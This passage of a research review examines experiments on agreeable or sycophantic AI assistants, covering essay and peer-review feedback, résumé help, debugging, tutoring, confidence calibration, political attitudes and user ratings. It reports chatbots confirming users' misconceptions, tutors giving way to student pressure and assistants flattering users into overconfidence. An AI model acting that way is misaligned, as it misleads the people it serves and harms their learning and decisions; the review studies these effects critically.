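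Each additional critical comment that a teaching assistant adopted from the AI was associated with a final score about half a point higher (*p* = 0.027). Adopted praise showed no such association (*p* = 0.81). These results are consistent with the idea that criticism improves drafts and praise doesn't, but the comments were not randomly assigned. The AI praised an essay only where it already met a requirement, which left less to improve.

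The scoring may also have favoured the AI group. GPT-4o checked each draft against a detailed list of requirements, and its judgements matched a human expert's 84.6% of the time. But the same checking process also produced the AI suggestions. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged something as missing, a student who added a sentence about it could get a higher score without improving the essay.

The teaching assistants found the AI stricter than they were, and several preferred it that way. They could easily check and dismiss an unnecessary objection, but they might never look again at a faulty passage the AI had approved. A student who gets feedback directly from an agreeable AI runs the same risk, and usually knows less about the subject than a teaching assistant does.

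### Criticism of drafts in the field

Two much larger field experiments tested whether automated criticism improves documents that matter to the people writing them. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports one from ICLR 2025, a major AI conference where researchers review each other's papers. The team randomly selected about half of the 44,831 reviews to receive AI feedback. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a selected review, the system typically posted three or four private comments on vague criticisms, misunderstandings or unprofessional remarks. One reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama, a language model. After the AI pointed out that the paper already gave results for Llama 2, the reviewer asked about Llama 3 instead.

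Reviewers could ignore the comments, and most did. They later revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. This comparison slightly exaggerates the effect, because the system posted nothing on 2,692 selected reviews that were already well written, while the control group includes such reviews. But reviewers still revised at least 22.4% of all selected reviews, more than twice the control rate.

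How much the reviews improved is less clear. Two AI researchers compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. Thakkar and colleagues chose these from reviews whose writers had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions. The result suggests that following the advice usually helped, but it doesn't describe the average review that received feedback. The researchers also didn't judge the control group's revisions, which may have been improvements too.

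The feedback added an average of 14 words to the selected reviews, including those whose writers changed nothing. Authors wrote 6% longer replies to the selected reviews, possibly because these reviews gave them more to respond to. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

The other field experiment tested whether help with writing got more people hired. Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2025), in *Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers’ resumes increases hires*, worked with an online labour market that nearly half a million people joined during the experiment in 2021. A random half of them had a tool that underlined errors in their profile, which served as their résumé, and suggested corrections. The tool, which predated ChatGPT, might suggest "Tiny rooms" in place of "Rooms that are tiny",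 but it did not write text of its own.

The paper's 2023 draft, by van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, analysed the 194,700 people who completed a profile and got the platform's approval. Employers hired 3.09% of the control group within a month, and the tool raised this rate by 0.25 percentage points, or 8% (95% interval 3% to 13%). People with the tool did not send more applications or ask for different pay, so the increase probably came from how employers responded to their profiles. Employers were no less satisfied with the people they hired from this group than with those they hired from the control group.

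The improvement in spelling seems too small to explain the effect on hiring. The tool raised the share of correctly spelled words from 96.40% to 96.49%, or about one extra correct word in every 16 résumés. In the control group, an error rate one percentage point higher was associated with only a 3% lower chance of being hired. The tool also reduced other errors, such as confusing similar words, which may have mattered more. The true effect on hiring could also be nearer the lower end of its interval.

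The error-checking software used in the analysis counted flowery phrasing as a style error, yet control-group jobseekers with more of these errors were, if anything, slightly more likely to get work. An assistant that removed every error the software flagged could therefore raise a résumé's score while making it less appealing to employers.

Neither field experiment varied how agreeable the assistant was, so they can't show whether an assistant that praised people's drafts would have led reviewers to revise less or jobseekers to find less work.

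## Learning and problem solving

A student who gets help with an essay will eventually have to write one alone, and a better essay today doesn't show that she has learned anything. The same is true in subjects with right answers. Suppose a girl thinks 1/2 + 3/4 is 4/6, because she adds the top numbers and the bottom numbers. An AI tutor could please her by confirming the 4/6, by giving her the right answer (5/4) as soon as she asks, or by praising her neat working. If it confirms her answer, she will get her homework wrong and probably repeat the mistake in the exam. If it gives her 5/4, her homework will be correct, but she may still fail the exam. Praise might not change her marks, but it could convince her that she understands fractions.

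Of these, only confirming 4/6 is sycophantic agreement. The answer 5/4 is correct, and a candid tutor might also give it, so an experiment that varies whether a tutor gives answers provides little evidence about agreement. Researchers also need separate measures of how well students perform with the assistant, how well they perform afterwards without it, and how much they feel they have learned, because a tutor can raise one while lowering another.

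### Debugging with an agreeable chatbot

*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of agreement in problem solving. The participants were 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning, in which a program learns to make predictions from data. Each student debugged two programs, one that predicted who had a high income and another that predicted the quality of wine, with a different chatbot for each. Both programs contained four planted mistakes. One mistake in the income program was that it didn't adjust for low earners outnumbering high earners ten to one, so it could look accurate while missing many of the high earners.

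Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. A separate model, which had the solutions, read each message and gave both chatbots a list of the student's likely misconceptions. Bo and colleagues told one chatbot to be sycophantic and gave the other no further instruction. The list made the second chatbot more likely to correct mistakes, so this chatbot was closer to a candid assistant than to a default one. On 80 questions that contained misconceptions, an AI judge found the sycophantic chatbot more validating 90% of the time and the other more accurate 68% of the time.

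Students wrote down what they thought was wrong with the program, then rated 12 statements about it from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). They had 10 to 15 minutes to improve the program with the chatbot's help, then rated the statements again.

| Outcome | Highly agreeable chatbot compared with the less agreeable one |
|---|---|
| Share of the possible improvement that students achieved | 4.8% compared with 49.3% |
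| Share of time spent on over-reliance | 47.4% compared with 3% |
| Share of questions that contained a misconception | No detectable difference |
| How often students relied on the chatbot | No detectable difference |
| Number of correct beliefs afterwards | No detectable difference |
| Feeling of having learned useful skills | No detectable difference |

In the first row, 0% stands for the faulty program and 100% for one with all four mistakes fixed. The 44.5-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.003), but the reported figures imply a 95% interval from about 17 to 72 points, so its size is very uncertain. Results with the agreeable chatbot also varied so much that some students must have made their program worse.

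Students asked both chatbots similar questions and relied on them equally often, which suggests that the chatbots' replies caused the difference in results. One student asked a question based on a wrong idea about the wine program. The agreeable chatbot confirmed the idea and supplied irrelevant code, and the student spent several turns trying to get that code to run.

The difference in over-reliance results partly from how it was defined. Bo and colleagues counted over-reliance when a student raised a wrong idea, the chatbot confirmed it and the student acted on it. A chatbot that corrects wrong ideas can rarely produce such a case, however carelessly students use it. The programs' scores are better evidence because they don't depend on how the researchers classified the conversations.

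Correcting students didn't always work either. One student thought the income program couldn't be overfitting (learning quirks of its data that don't hold elsewhere). The less agreeable chatbot told the student directly that the program was overfitting, but the student ignored the suggested fix and later rated the chatbot unreliable.

The evidence on students' beliefs is weaker than the evidence on their programs. Initially wrong beliefs moved significantly towards the truth with the less agreeable chatbot but not with the agreeable one. This result shows only that the agreeable chatbot failed to correct misconceptions, although Bo and colleagues conclude that sycophancy can reinforce them. When the researchers weighted the ratings by confidence, students' beliefs were less accurate after they used the agreeable chatbot. The estimates imply a difference of about 22 points for lighter users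 of AI and only about 4 points for heavier ones, but 24 students are too few to establish that experience protects people.

Most students didn't recognise what was different about the chatbots. Seven described a difference related to agreement, five noticed something else, such as tone or formatting, and twelve noticed nothing. Some attributed the difference to themselves, including one who thought he had done worse with the agreeable chatbot because he had asked it uninformed questions. But students did notice some of the consequences. They rated their improvement as greater with the less agreeable chatbot and said it had offered more alternative ideas.

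The experiment probably exaggerates the harm to students in ordinary use. Bo and colleagues encouraged participants to state their own theories, because pilot tests had shown that the two chatbots gave similar replies to open requests such as "tell me what's wrong with the code". They also acknowledge that the list of misconceptions may have made the less agreeable chatbot unrealistically good at correcting people. All the students were aged 20 to 23 and attended the same university.

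Students did not debug a new program alone afterwards, so the experiment shows a large effect on their performance with AI help but not whether they retained less. They made almost no progress on average with the agreeable chatbot, but the experiment had no group without AI, and students in such a group might have made none.

Ordinary AI tutors aren't instructed to be sycophantic, but students can push them towards agreement. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, tested whether two models would stick to a correction when a simulated student resisted it. The student might appeal to authority by saying that his notes proved him right, appeal to feelings by asking the tutor not to tell him he was wrong, or defend an elementary mistake with advanced jargon. For example, a student with a mistaken idea about basic mechanics might bring up relativity. GPT-5.2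 gave way more often to appeals to authority and feelings than to jargon, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was quite vulnerable to jargon.

These results come from scripted conversations, so they don't show how often real students push back in these ways or what they learn when a tutor gives in. The replies were also hard to score because a polite correction can look like giving in. Kasneci and Kasneci accept that some deference is appropriate, such as following a teacher's notation, and count a reply as sycophantic only if it endorses or obscures a misconception under pressure.

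### Answers on request

Most classroom experiments study AI that helps students with answers rather than AI that agrees with them. The best known appears in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), published in *PNAS* in 2025. Nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each, a teacher reviewed a topic, then students worked through practice problems and took an exam without notes or laptops. Each exam question closely resembled one of the practice problems.

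The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of help during practice. Some classes had only their textbooks and notes. Others had an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, which knew the problem and had instructions to help solve it. The rest had a guarded tutor, whose prompt contained the correct solution and teachers' advice on common mistakes, and told it to give hints without revealing the answer. The study's 2024 draft, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports the results behind these adjusted scores:

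| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Guarded tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than the textbook group in practice but 17% lower in the exam, a difference of 5.4 percentage points, or about 0.2 SD (95% interval roughly 1 to 10 points). The guarded tutor more than doubled practice scores, but its students did no better in the exam than the textbook group. Anyone who judged the two tools by practice scores alone would have concluded that both helped students learn.

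Bastani and colleagues think students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored lower on the exam mainly because they relied on it too much and did less of the work themselves. The chatbot was also often wrong. When the researchers sent it the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", it answered correctly only 51% of the time. But if its errors had caused most of the harm, students should have done especially badly on exam questions that resembled problems it often got wrong. The researchers detected no such pattern for errors in reasoning and only a weak one for arithmetic errors, which were much rarer.

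This experiment varied whether the AI gave students answers, not whether it agreed with them. Neither prompt told the model to support a student's view, and a student who only asks for the answer hasn't offered one. The guarded tutor may have corrected more wrong ideas because it had the solutions, but the comparison can't separate that possible effect from the effect of withholding answers. It does show that an assistant can harm learning by doing what a student asks, even if it never confirms a mistake.

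Students didn't notice the problem. Those who had used the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had learned less or done worse in the exam, and users of the guarded tutor thought they had done significantly better than they would have without it, although their scores were no higher than the textbook group's.

Two Danish experiments found that a tutor designed for learning can increase learning as well as prevent this loss. The University of Copenhagen (2025) reports that students using its ChatTutor learned more than those using ChatGPT or no AI, in a study of 175 students and a repeat with 234 high school students. These experiments compared different kinds of help, so they don't isolate the effect of agreement either.

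### Correcting mistakes

*From Intuition to Understanding* (Weijers, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI tutor that disagrees with students can help them understand why they are wrong. The study involved 165 students in an introductory university physics course, who took a test of common misconceptions about force and motion, learned which questions they had got wrong and explained their reasoning. The treatment group then discussed each mistake with GPT-4o, which had instructions to correct the misconception. The control group talked to the AI about historical physicists.

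Both groups scored about 51% at the start. On a second test straight after the conversations, the treatment group averaged 73.2% and the control group 62.7%, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.001). Weijers and colleagues analysed only the 141 students who passed an attention check and spent at least five minutes on the second test. This filter could have biased the comparison if the long session made weaker students rush more in one group than in the other.

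The researchers presented the AI to students as a "peer" and warned them that it could get up to 40% of questions wrong. Physics graduate students later read all 822 conversations in the treatment group and found at least one definite error in nearly 20% of them. In 11%, the AI explained the key concept inaccurately. Yet students did about equally well on the matching question in the second test whether the AI had explained the concept clearly, inaccurately or not at all.

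Weijers and colleagues suggest that thinking through a mistake matters more than the quality of the explanation. That may be true, but they did not assign good and bad explanations at random, and only one grader rated each conversation. A sycophantic tutor could also still do harm. These students already knew that their answers were wrong, whereas the students in Bo and colleagues' experiment did not know which of their beliefs were mistaken. A student may reconsider her answer even if the explanation is inaccurate, but she has no reason to reconsider it if the tutor tells her she was right.

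Newer systems also tend to start from students' known mistakes. In *StudentBench* (2026), human and AI tutors received each student's errors from an earlier test, and both produced equivalent gains (differing by less than 0.25 SD) on questions from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. A tutor that has a list of a student's errors has less opportunity to endorse them by accident.

Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, compared different ways of correcting people. They recruited 400 US adults on Prolific who had failed a question about writing an equation for a fence. Each person attempted three more fence problems and received one of four kinds of feedback:

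- the correct equation, with no explanation
- the same equation with a standard explanation and a diagram
- the standard explanation plus an AI's account of the person's own error
- a conversation with an AI tutor that held back the answer and asked guiding questions

In one problem, a dog daycare has 500 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard with a 10-foot gate. A participant proposed x + 2y = 500, leaving out the whole side that contained the gate. The tutor complimented the use of variables, then asked what the equation would be without a gate. After two more questions, the participant reached 2x + 2y − 10 = 500. The tutor was agreeable in manner and gave praise throughout, but it never accepted the wrong equation.

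Participants reached the right answer while talking with the tutor after 64% of their errors. On test questions similar to the practice problems, they scored 9 percentage points higher than people who had received explanations (0.24 SD). This difference was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and the researchers had predicted no benefit. The tutor gave no detectable advantage on two other questions, which tested different or combined skills. The tutoring session took 13.3 minutes, compared with about seven in the other groups, so extra practice time may explain some of the gain.

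People who received an AI explanation of their own error did not score detectably higher than those who received the standard explanation. People who saw only the correct equation learned about as much as those who received explanations. A candid assistant may therefore provide much of the benefit just by telling people they are wrong and showing them the right answer. But every group received that information, so the experiment can't show how much worse people would have done with an assistant that confirmed their mistakes.

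Scores on the kind of problem participants had originally failed rose from 15% to 64%, with little difference between the groups. The increase probably overstates what they learned, because Asher and colleagues had selected people who got that kind of problem wrong, and some of them would have done better on a second attempt anyway.

### The feeling of having learned

People in the tutoring group also felt 0.52 SD better prepared than those who had received explanations, about twice the difference in their scores on the practised skills. The reported figures imply that people who received explanations rated their feedback about 0.34 SD more helpful than those who saw only the correct equation. Their scores on the practised skills were only about 0.11 SD higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

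Hall and Hart's experiment, published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2026, varied how agreeable a chatbot was and measured users' feeling of learning. According to Lee's *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (2026), a Korean article about the study, 438 people each chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated their thinking, one challenged it and one was a popular model with no special instructions.

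People felt they had learned more from the challenging chatbot than from the validating one, although they liked it less. They also wrote longer messages to the challenging chatbot and developed their thoughts in more depth, which Hall and Hart interpret as showing greater mental effort. The ordinary chatbot produced about as much engagement as the validating one, which fits other evidence that default assistants already tend to agree with users.

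Lee's opening summary says that people learned more from the challenging chatbot, but the experiment recorded only how much they thought they had learned. A test would have been hard to write because relationship problems have no single correct answer. Longer messages don't necessarily show deeper thought either. Someone whose chatbot keeps objecting might write more to defend herself, without changing her mind or noticing anything new. As Lee points out, the study didn't measure whether people made better decisions.

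Bo and colleagues, by contrast, found no detectable difference in how much students felt they had learned, although the two chatbots led to very different results. With only 24 students, they could have missed a moderate difference. The comparison chatbots also differed, as Hall and Hart's questioned people's views, which is easy to notice, while Bo and colleagues' mostly corrected specific errors in code. People may feel that they have learned when a conversation is demanding, whether or not it makes them more accurate. In the 2-4-6 experiment, people's impressions misled them in the other direction, as those who received confirming examples became surer of rules that were wrong.

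### Tutors in real courses

As of December 2026, no published trial appears to have randomized a tutor's agreeableness over a school or university course. Researchers have varied many other features. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a Munich experiment in which 452 programming students did a Java exercise with a guided tutor, with ChatGPT or without AI. In another, 334 students in Berlin studied economics with a textbook alone, with an AI tutor available throughout or with one available only after ten minutes of reading. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) mentions a semester-long trial that randomly varied the type of AI feedback 329 students received.

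The trial in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) came somewhat closer to varying a tutor's manner by randomly assigning students to tutors with different teaching styles. One tutor asked students to explain their reasoning, another gave them structured, repetitive practice, and the last was presented as a "learning buddy" instead of an instructor. The styles had no clear effect on exam scores, but the estimates were imprecise. A learning buddy might also be friendlier without being any more likely to accept a wrong answer.

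A course-level trial might find only a small effect of agreeableness, because many students rarely use the tutors they are given. Asher and colleagues describe a two-year trial of Khanmigo, an AI tutor from Khan Academy, in 18 middle schools. The median student turned to the tutor in only 17% of the sessions in which she made mistakes, and about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Access to the tutor raised standardised test scores by 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year. A more candid tutor can't correct mistakes that students never show it, so the difference in average scores between a candid tutor and an agreeable one could be smaller than that, even if the difference was large for students who discussed their reasoning.

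## Confidence and calibration

Good advice should make people surer of their answers, because it gives them better reasons. Too little confidence can also do harm, since a shopkeeper who doubts a sound plan may pay for checks she doesn't need or drop the plan. An assistant that raises confidence therefore does harm only when people become surer than their accuracy justifies, so researchers have to measure both how sure people are and how often they are right.

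### Overconfidence, the Brier score and discrimination

Overconfidence is a person's average confidence minus the share of her answers that are correct. The Brier score, which meteorologists use to grade weather forecasts, looks at each answer separately. If *c* is her confidence in an answer, and *y* is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, then

Brier score = average of (*c* − *y*)².

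Lower scores are better. A perfect score is zero, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

Discrimination means being surer when right than when wrong. Researchers often measure it with a statistic called the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a person was surer of a randomly chosen right answer than of a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means that her confidence doesn't help distinguish her right answers from her wrong ones, and an AUC of 1 means that she was surer of every right answer than of any wrong one.

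Suppose a woman answers ten questions, is 80% sure of each answer and gets six right. After she takes advice, she is 90% sure of each answer and gets seven right.

| | Before advice | After advice |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 80% | 90% |
| Share correct | 60% | 70% |
| Overconfidence | 20 points | 20 points |
| Brier score | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| AUC | 0.5 | 0.5 |

After the advice, each of her seven right answers contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each of her three wrong ones contributes 0.9² = 0.81, which averages to 0.25. She is as overconfident as before, but her Brier score has improved because she is right more often. If she had got seven right and stayed 80% sure, her score would have been 0.22, so the extra confidence cancelled half of the improvement she would have had. If the advice had raised her confidence to 90% without correcting any answers, her score would have worsened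 to 0.33.

In both columns she is equally sure of everything, so she can't tell which answers to check. Suppose the advice had instead left her 96% sure of the seven right answers and 76% sure of the three wrong ones. Her average confidence would still be 90% and her overconfidence still 20 points, but her AUC would be 1 and her Brier score 0.17. She could find all her mistakes by checking the three answers she was least sure of. Unlike an assistant that endorses everything, a candid one can help people separate right answers from wrong ones in this way. *Position* (2026), a paper on how AI systems could monitor their own errors, warns that researchers can confuse different faults in people's confidence unless they measure each fault separately.

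People use their confidence to decide what to do next. Suppose the van buyer would lose $4,000 on an unsound plan, and a $600 consultation would reveal the problem in time. If he is 80% sure of his plan, he expects to lose 0.2 × $4,000 = $800 without the consultation, so he pays for it. If an assistant makes him 90% sure, he expects to lose only $400, so he skips it. But if plans like his are sound only 70% of the time, skipping it leaves him with an average loss of $1,200, twice the price of the consultation.

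### Political opinions

Rathje and colleagues tested whether an agreeable chatbot makes people surer of their political views. Their preprint, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, reports three online experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked briefly with GPT-4o. Three groups discussed gun control with an ordinary, an agreeable or a challenging chatbot, and a control group talked to a chatbot about owning dogs and cats. Before and after the conversation, people rated how much they agreed with gun control and how certain they were.

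The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people, using GPT-5 and three other topics: abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third had 1,183 participants, used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, and left out the ordinary chatbot. The agreeable and challenging chatbots each came in two versions, one that gave facts and one that only validated or objected.

According to Tech Policy Press, the agreeable chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme (farther from the middle of the scale) and raised their certainty by 4.04 points. The challenging chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group and also lowered certainty. The two groups ended up about five points apart in extremity, but only about half of that gap came from agreement. These changes are small. On a scale from 0 to 100, the agreeable chatbot would move someone's support for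 gun control from 70 to about 73.

The ordinary chatbot did not significantly increase the extremity of people's views, although Rathje and colleagues had predicted that it would. A chatbot can lean towards people's views without making those views more extreme, as Conlon and Schwardmann found for economic choices. Tech Policy Press's conclusion that the default model wasn't behaving sycophantically therefore doesn't follow from this result.

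In the third experiment, people who got facts from an agreeable chatbot ended up with more extreme attitudes than people who got facts from a challenging one. There was no such difference when the chatbots gave no facts. The conclusion that one-sided facts, rather than validation, make attitudes more extreme is based on these results. But the comparison is between agreement and challenge, so it doesn't show how much of the gap came from supportive facts making people's views more extreme and how much from opposing facts making them less extreme.

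None of these results on attitudes can show miscalibration. Support for gun control is neither correct nor incorrect, so people's certainty can't be compared with how often they are right. Someone who becomes four points more certain may have grown dogmatic, or may have thought the question through for the first time. Researchers could measure calibration by asking people about the facts behind the opinion, such as whether a particular law reduced gun deaths, and how sure they are of their answers.

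How people became surer is still a reason for concern, because a chatbot they considered unbiased had given them facts selected to suit them. In Batista and Griffiths' 2-4-6 experiment, examples selected the same way made people surer of wrong rules.

Agreeable chatbots also led people to rate themselves further above average on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy. This comes closer to showing overconfidence, since only half of any group can be above its median. If 70 out of 100 people place themselves in the top half, at least 20 of them must be wrong, and if flattery raises the number to 75, at least 25 must be. The group has become less accurate, although we can't tell which individuals are mistaken. But the effect may not build up over time. Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial found no detectable difference in such self-ratings between users of agreeable and neutral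 assistants.

### Certainty about economic choices

After each of the 30 economic tasks, Conlon and Schwardmann asked people how sure they were of their choice. For example, someone who had sent $2.00 in the dictator game rated how certain she was that her best decision was between $1.90 and $2.10. She then rated how certain she was that the right amount was above $1.50 rather than below it. People earned nothing extra for well-calibrated answers, since most of the tasks have no correct answer.

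The table below shows results for the first question alongside the size of people's errors. In each cell, the first figure is a simple comparison with the no-chat condition, and the second also adjusts for stable differences between people and between tasks.

| Change compared with no chat, in SD | Baseline assistant | More sycophantic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Error, seven objective tasks | −0.12 / −0.12 | −0.10 / −0.04 |
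| Certainty, seven objective tasks | +0.16 / +0.14 | +0.17 / +0.17 |
| Certainty, 23 subjective tasks | +0.13 / +0.12 | +0.20 / +0.19 |

People became more confident after talking to either assistant, on both kinds of task, and chance is unlikely to explain any of these increases. On the objective tasks, the baseline assistant also made people more accurate, so their extra confidence had some justification.

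These results don't show whether people became too certain. One row measures errors relative to how much people's choices vary, while the others measure certainty relative to how much people's certainty varies, so a change of 0.12 in the first can't be compared with a change of 0.16 in the others. The extra certainty would have improved people's calibration if they had been less sure than they should have been, but it could have made it worse if they were already too sure.

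The experiment did collect the answers needed to test whether either assistant made people more overconfident. For each objective task, researchers could compare how certain people were that the right answer lay close to their own with how often it did. If people were 65% sure on average that the correct tax bill lay within the range they were asked about, but it lay there 40% of the time, they would be overconfident by 25 percentage points. Researchers could calculate this gap for each arm and compare the results.

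The more sycophantic assistant raised people's certainty on objective tasks by about as much as the baseline assistant did. Depending on the analysis, it improved their accuracy either nearly as much as the baseline or only about a third as much. If the smaller estimate is right, people became about as confident with much less improvement in accuracy. But the two assistants did not differ significantly at the 5% level on either outcome, so the data are also compatible with both producing the same gains in confidence and accuracy.

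The effect of agreement is clearer on subjective tasks, where certainty rose by 0.07 SD more with the more sycophantic assistant, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.001). A sentence added to that assistant's prompt told it to help people feel confident, and it seems to have done so. There is no way to tell whether the extra confidence was excessive.

When asked which side of a threshold was right, people who hadn't had a chat and leaned towards the higher option were 0.80 SD surer that the best choice was a high one than people who leaned towards the lower option. The more sycophantic assistant widened this gap by 0.12 SD (95% interval 0.05 to 0.19), making people surer that they were on the right side, but left their choices about as far apart as before. The baseline assistant narrowed the gap by 0.07 SD, or by 0.05 SD in the second analysis, which is statistically indistinguishable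 from zero. Someone might therefore send the same $2.00 after talking to either assistant but be less willing to reconsider after talking to the more sycophantic one.

Conlon and Schwardmann also asked people to guess what share of the other participants had chosen above the threshold. A guess within five percentage points of the correct share could earn a 25-cent bonus. People tended to think that others shared their leaning. In the no-chat arm, those leaning towards the higher option guessed 0.55 SD higher than those leaning towards the lower one. Both groups were estimating the same number, so at least one group was wrong.

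After a chat with the baseline assistant, the two groups' guesses were closer together by 0.07 SD in the simple comparison and 0.11 SD in the second analysis. The more sycophantic assistant left the gap about the same. An ordinary assistant may therefore give people a slightly better sense of how many others disagree with them, and extra agreement seems to remove that benefit. However, the difference between the two assistants is significant only in the second analysis (*p* = 0.03), and guesses can move closer together without becoming more accurate.

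### How well people judge AI answers and their own

Steyvers and colleagues measured calibration more directly in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), although they varied the model's explanations rather than its agreement with people. They compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. People were generally worse calibrated than the model, and worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Both gaps narrowed for all three models when the researchers matched the type of explanation to the model's confidence.

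Part of people's misjudgement therefore comes from the style of the model's explanations, which a company could change. If an assistant has low confidence in the van buyer's $8,000 figure but endorses it in the same assured tone it would use for a sound one, he can't tell that its confidence is low. A more tentative reply might lead him to check the figure, even if it didn't contradict him.

People are also bad at noticing when an AI overstates its confidence. In an experiment reported in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), only 26% of the participants who got advice from an overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident, and most thought its confidence was about right.

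| | Well-calibrated AI | Overconfident AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rate at which people adopted its advice | 57.0% | 69.6% |
| Rate at which people misused its advice | 28.2% | 41.3% |

The overconfident AI made people more willing to take its advice, including when they shouldn't have. An agreeable assistant might have a similar effect if it sounds sure that the user is right. But this AI overstated its confidence regardless of what users believed, so the experiment doesn't show whether people are better or worse at noticing false confidence when it supports their own view.

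People can also misjudge the work they do with an assistant. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, published in *Computers in Human Behavior*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues had participants complete a series of tasks with ChatGPT and then estimate how well they had done. Everyone estimated badly, according to Briefly's *AI Is Causing a Grim New Twist on the Dunning-Kruger Effect*. The Dunning-Kruger effect is the tendency of people who do worst at a task to overestimate themselves most, while skilled people often underestimate themselves.

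But using AI doesn't always make people overrate themselves. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) describes an experiment in which 704 people predicted their scores on a six-question test. One group had no AI, another had an AI assistant, and three more had an assistant combined with feedback on their own thinking, rewards for effort, or both. On average, all five groups underestimated their scores, including by 0.93 questions in the group without AI and 0.53 in the group with only the assistant. Because individual predictions varied widely, many people in every group must still have overestimated their scores.

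The smaller underestimate is weak evidence that AI had any effect, because the five groups did not differ significantly overall (*p* = 0.22) and this was the largest of the ten gaps between pairs of groups. It could mean that AI users were slightly more confident and, in this case, better calibrated on average.

The assistant did not detectably affect discrimination either. The average AUC was 0.75 without AI and 0.70 with the assistant alone. These averages leave out people who got everything right or everything wrong, because the AUC compares right answers with wrong ones. The remaining participants in both groups could partly tell which of their answers to doubt.

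## User satisfaction set against outcomes

Companies use people's ratings to decide how their assistants behave, so it matters whether people give high ratings to advice that serves them badly. The van buyer would probably give a thumbs-up to the assistant that confirmed his $8,000 estimate, and he would do so minutes after the chat, long before his first empty winter. But Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people who were asked in general what they expect from AI mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value.

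A study can show that people prefer worse advice only if it measures both how they rate an assistant and how well they do with it. Many studies measure only the rating, and others provide no way to tell which group did better.

### Evidence that people prefer agreement

In all three of Cheng and colleagues' experiments on personal conflicts, people preferred the replies that took their side. After the live chats, they rated the agreeable assistant 0.46 points higher for quality on a seven-point scale (95% interval 0.27 to 0.66). They were also 0.61 points more inclined to return to it with similar questions (0.33 to 0.88), and they trusted its competence and integrity more. The same people came away more certain that they had been right and less willing to make amends.

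The other assistant in that experiment told every participant that they had behaved badly, so the ratings may reflect a dislike of being condemned more than a preference for agreement.

Ibrahim and colleagues offered people milder alternatives. In their choice experiment, 500 participants had three exchanges each with an agreeable, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% preferred the agreeable one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. The reported test statistic implies that about 25% and 20% preferred the other two. Neither the topic nor the order of the conversations made a detectable difference.

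People seem to have picked the agreeable assistant because it made them feel understood, rather than because of its advice. They were no more likely than people who picked another assistant to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. The experiment ended once people had chosen, so it can't show whether they chose badly.

In the same team's longer, three-week trial, people with the agreeable assistant found their conversations more helpful than people with the neutral one did, and felt better afterward. They also felt increasingly understood by the assistant over the three weeks, but were slightly less satisfied with their contact with other people. This is some evidence that people can like an assistant that leaves them worse off, though the loss was only about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale.

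### More agreement than people are used to

Extra agreement from the chatbot did not raise ratings in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment on economic choices. After each chat, participants rated how useful and enjoyable it was on five-point scales. They then chose between the same chatbot and a different one for a later task. They knew the researchers would honor this choice for 1% of participants, which gave them a reason to answer honestly.

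| | Average | More sycophantic compared with baseline | GPT-5.2 compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (1 to 5) | 3.52 | −0.07 | +0.18 |
| Enjoyment (1 to 5) | 3.51 | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Wanted the same chatbot again | 65% | −1.5 points | +5.3 points |

Extra agreement had tiny effects, and the one on reuse could be due to chance (*p* < 0.10). But with about 5,000 chats in each arm, the estimates are precise enough to rule out a large preference for the more sycophantic assistant. People cared more about which model they had, and preferred the newer one.

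Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already supply about as much validation as users want. They found that people didn't want more agreement than the baseline gave, but they can't tell whether people would have been just as happy with less, because their study had no candid arm.

People also had some idea of when advice would help. Before each task, they could ask to discuss it with an AI in place of a later task. They asked more often for complex tasks and tasks with a right answer, and less often for moral and strategic ones. They later rated the chats they had asked for as more useful and enjoyable. There was no sign that they sought AI advice more on tasks where it moderated their choices less.

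### Four assistants, from candid to strongly agreeable

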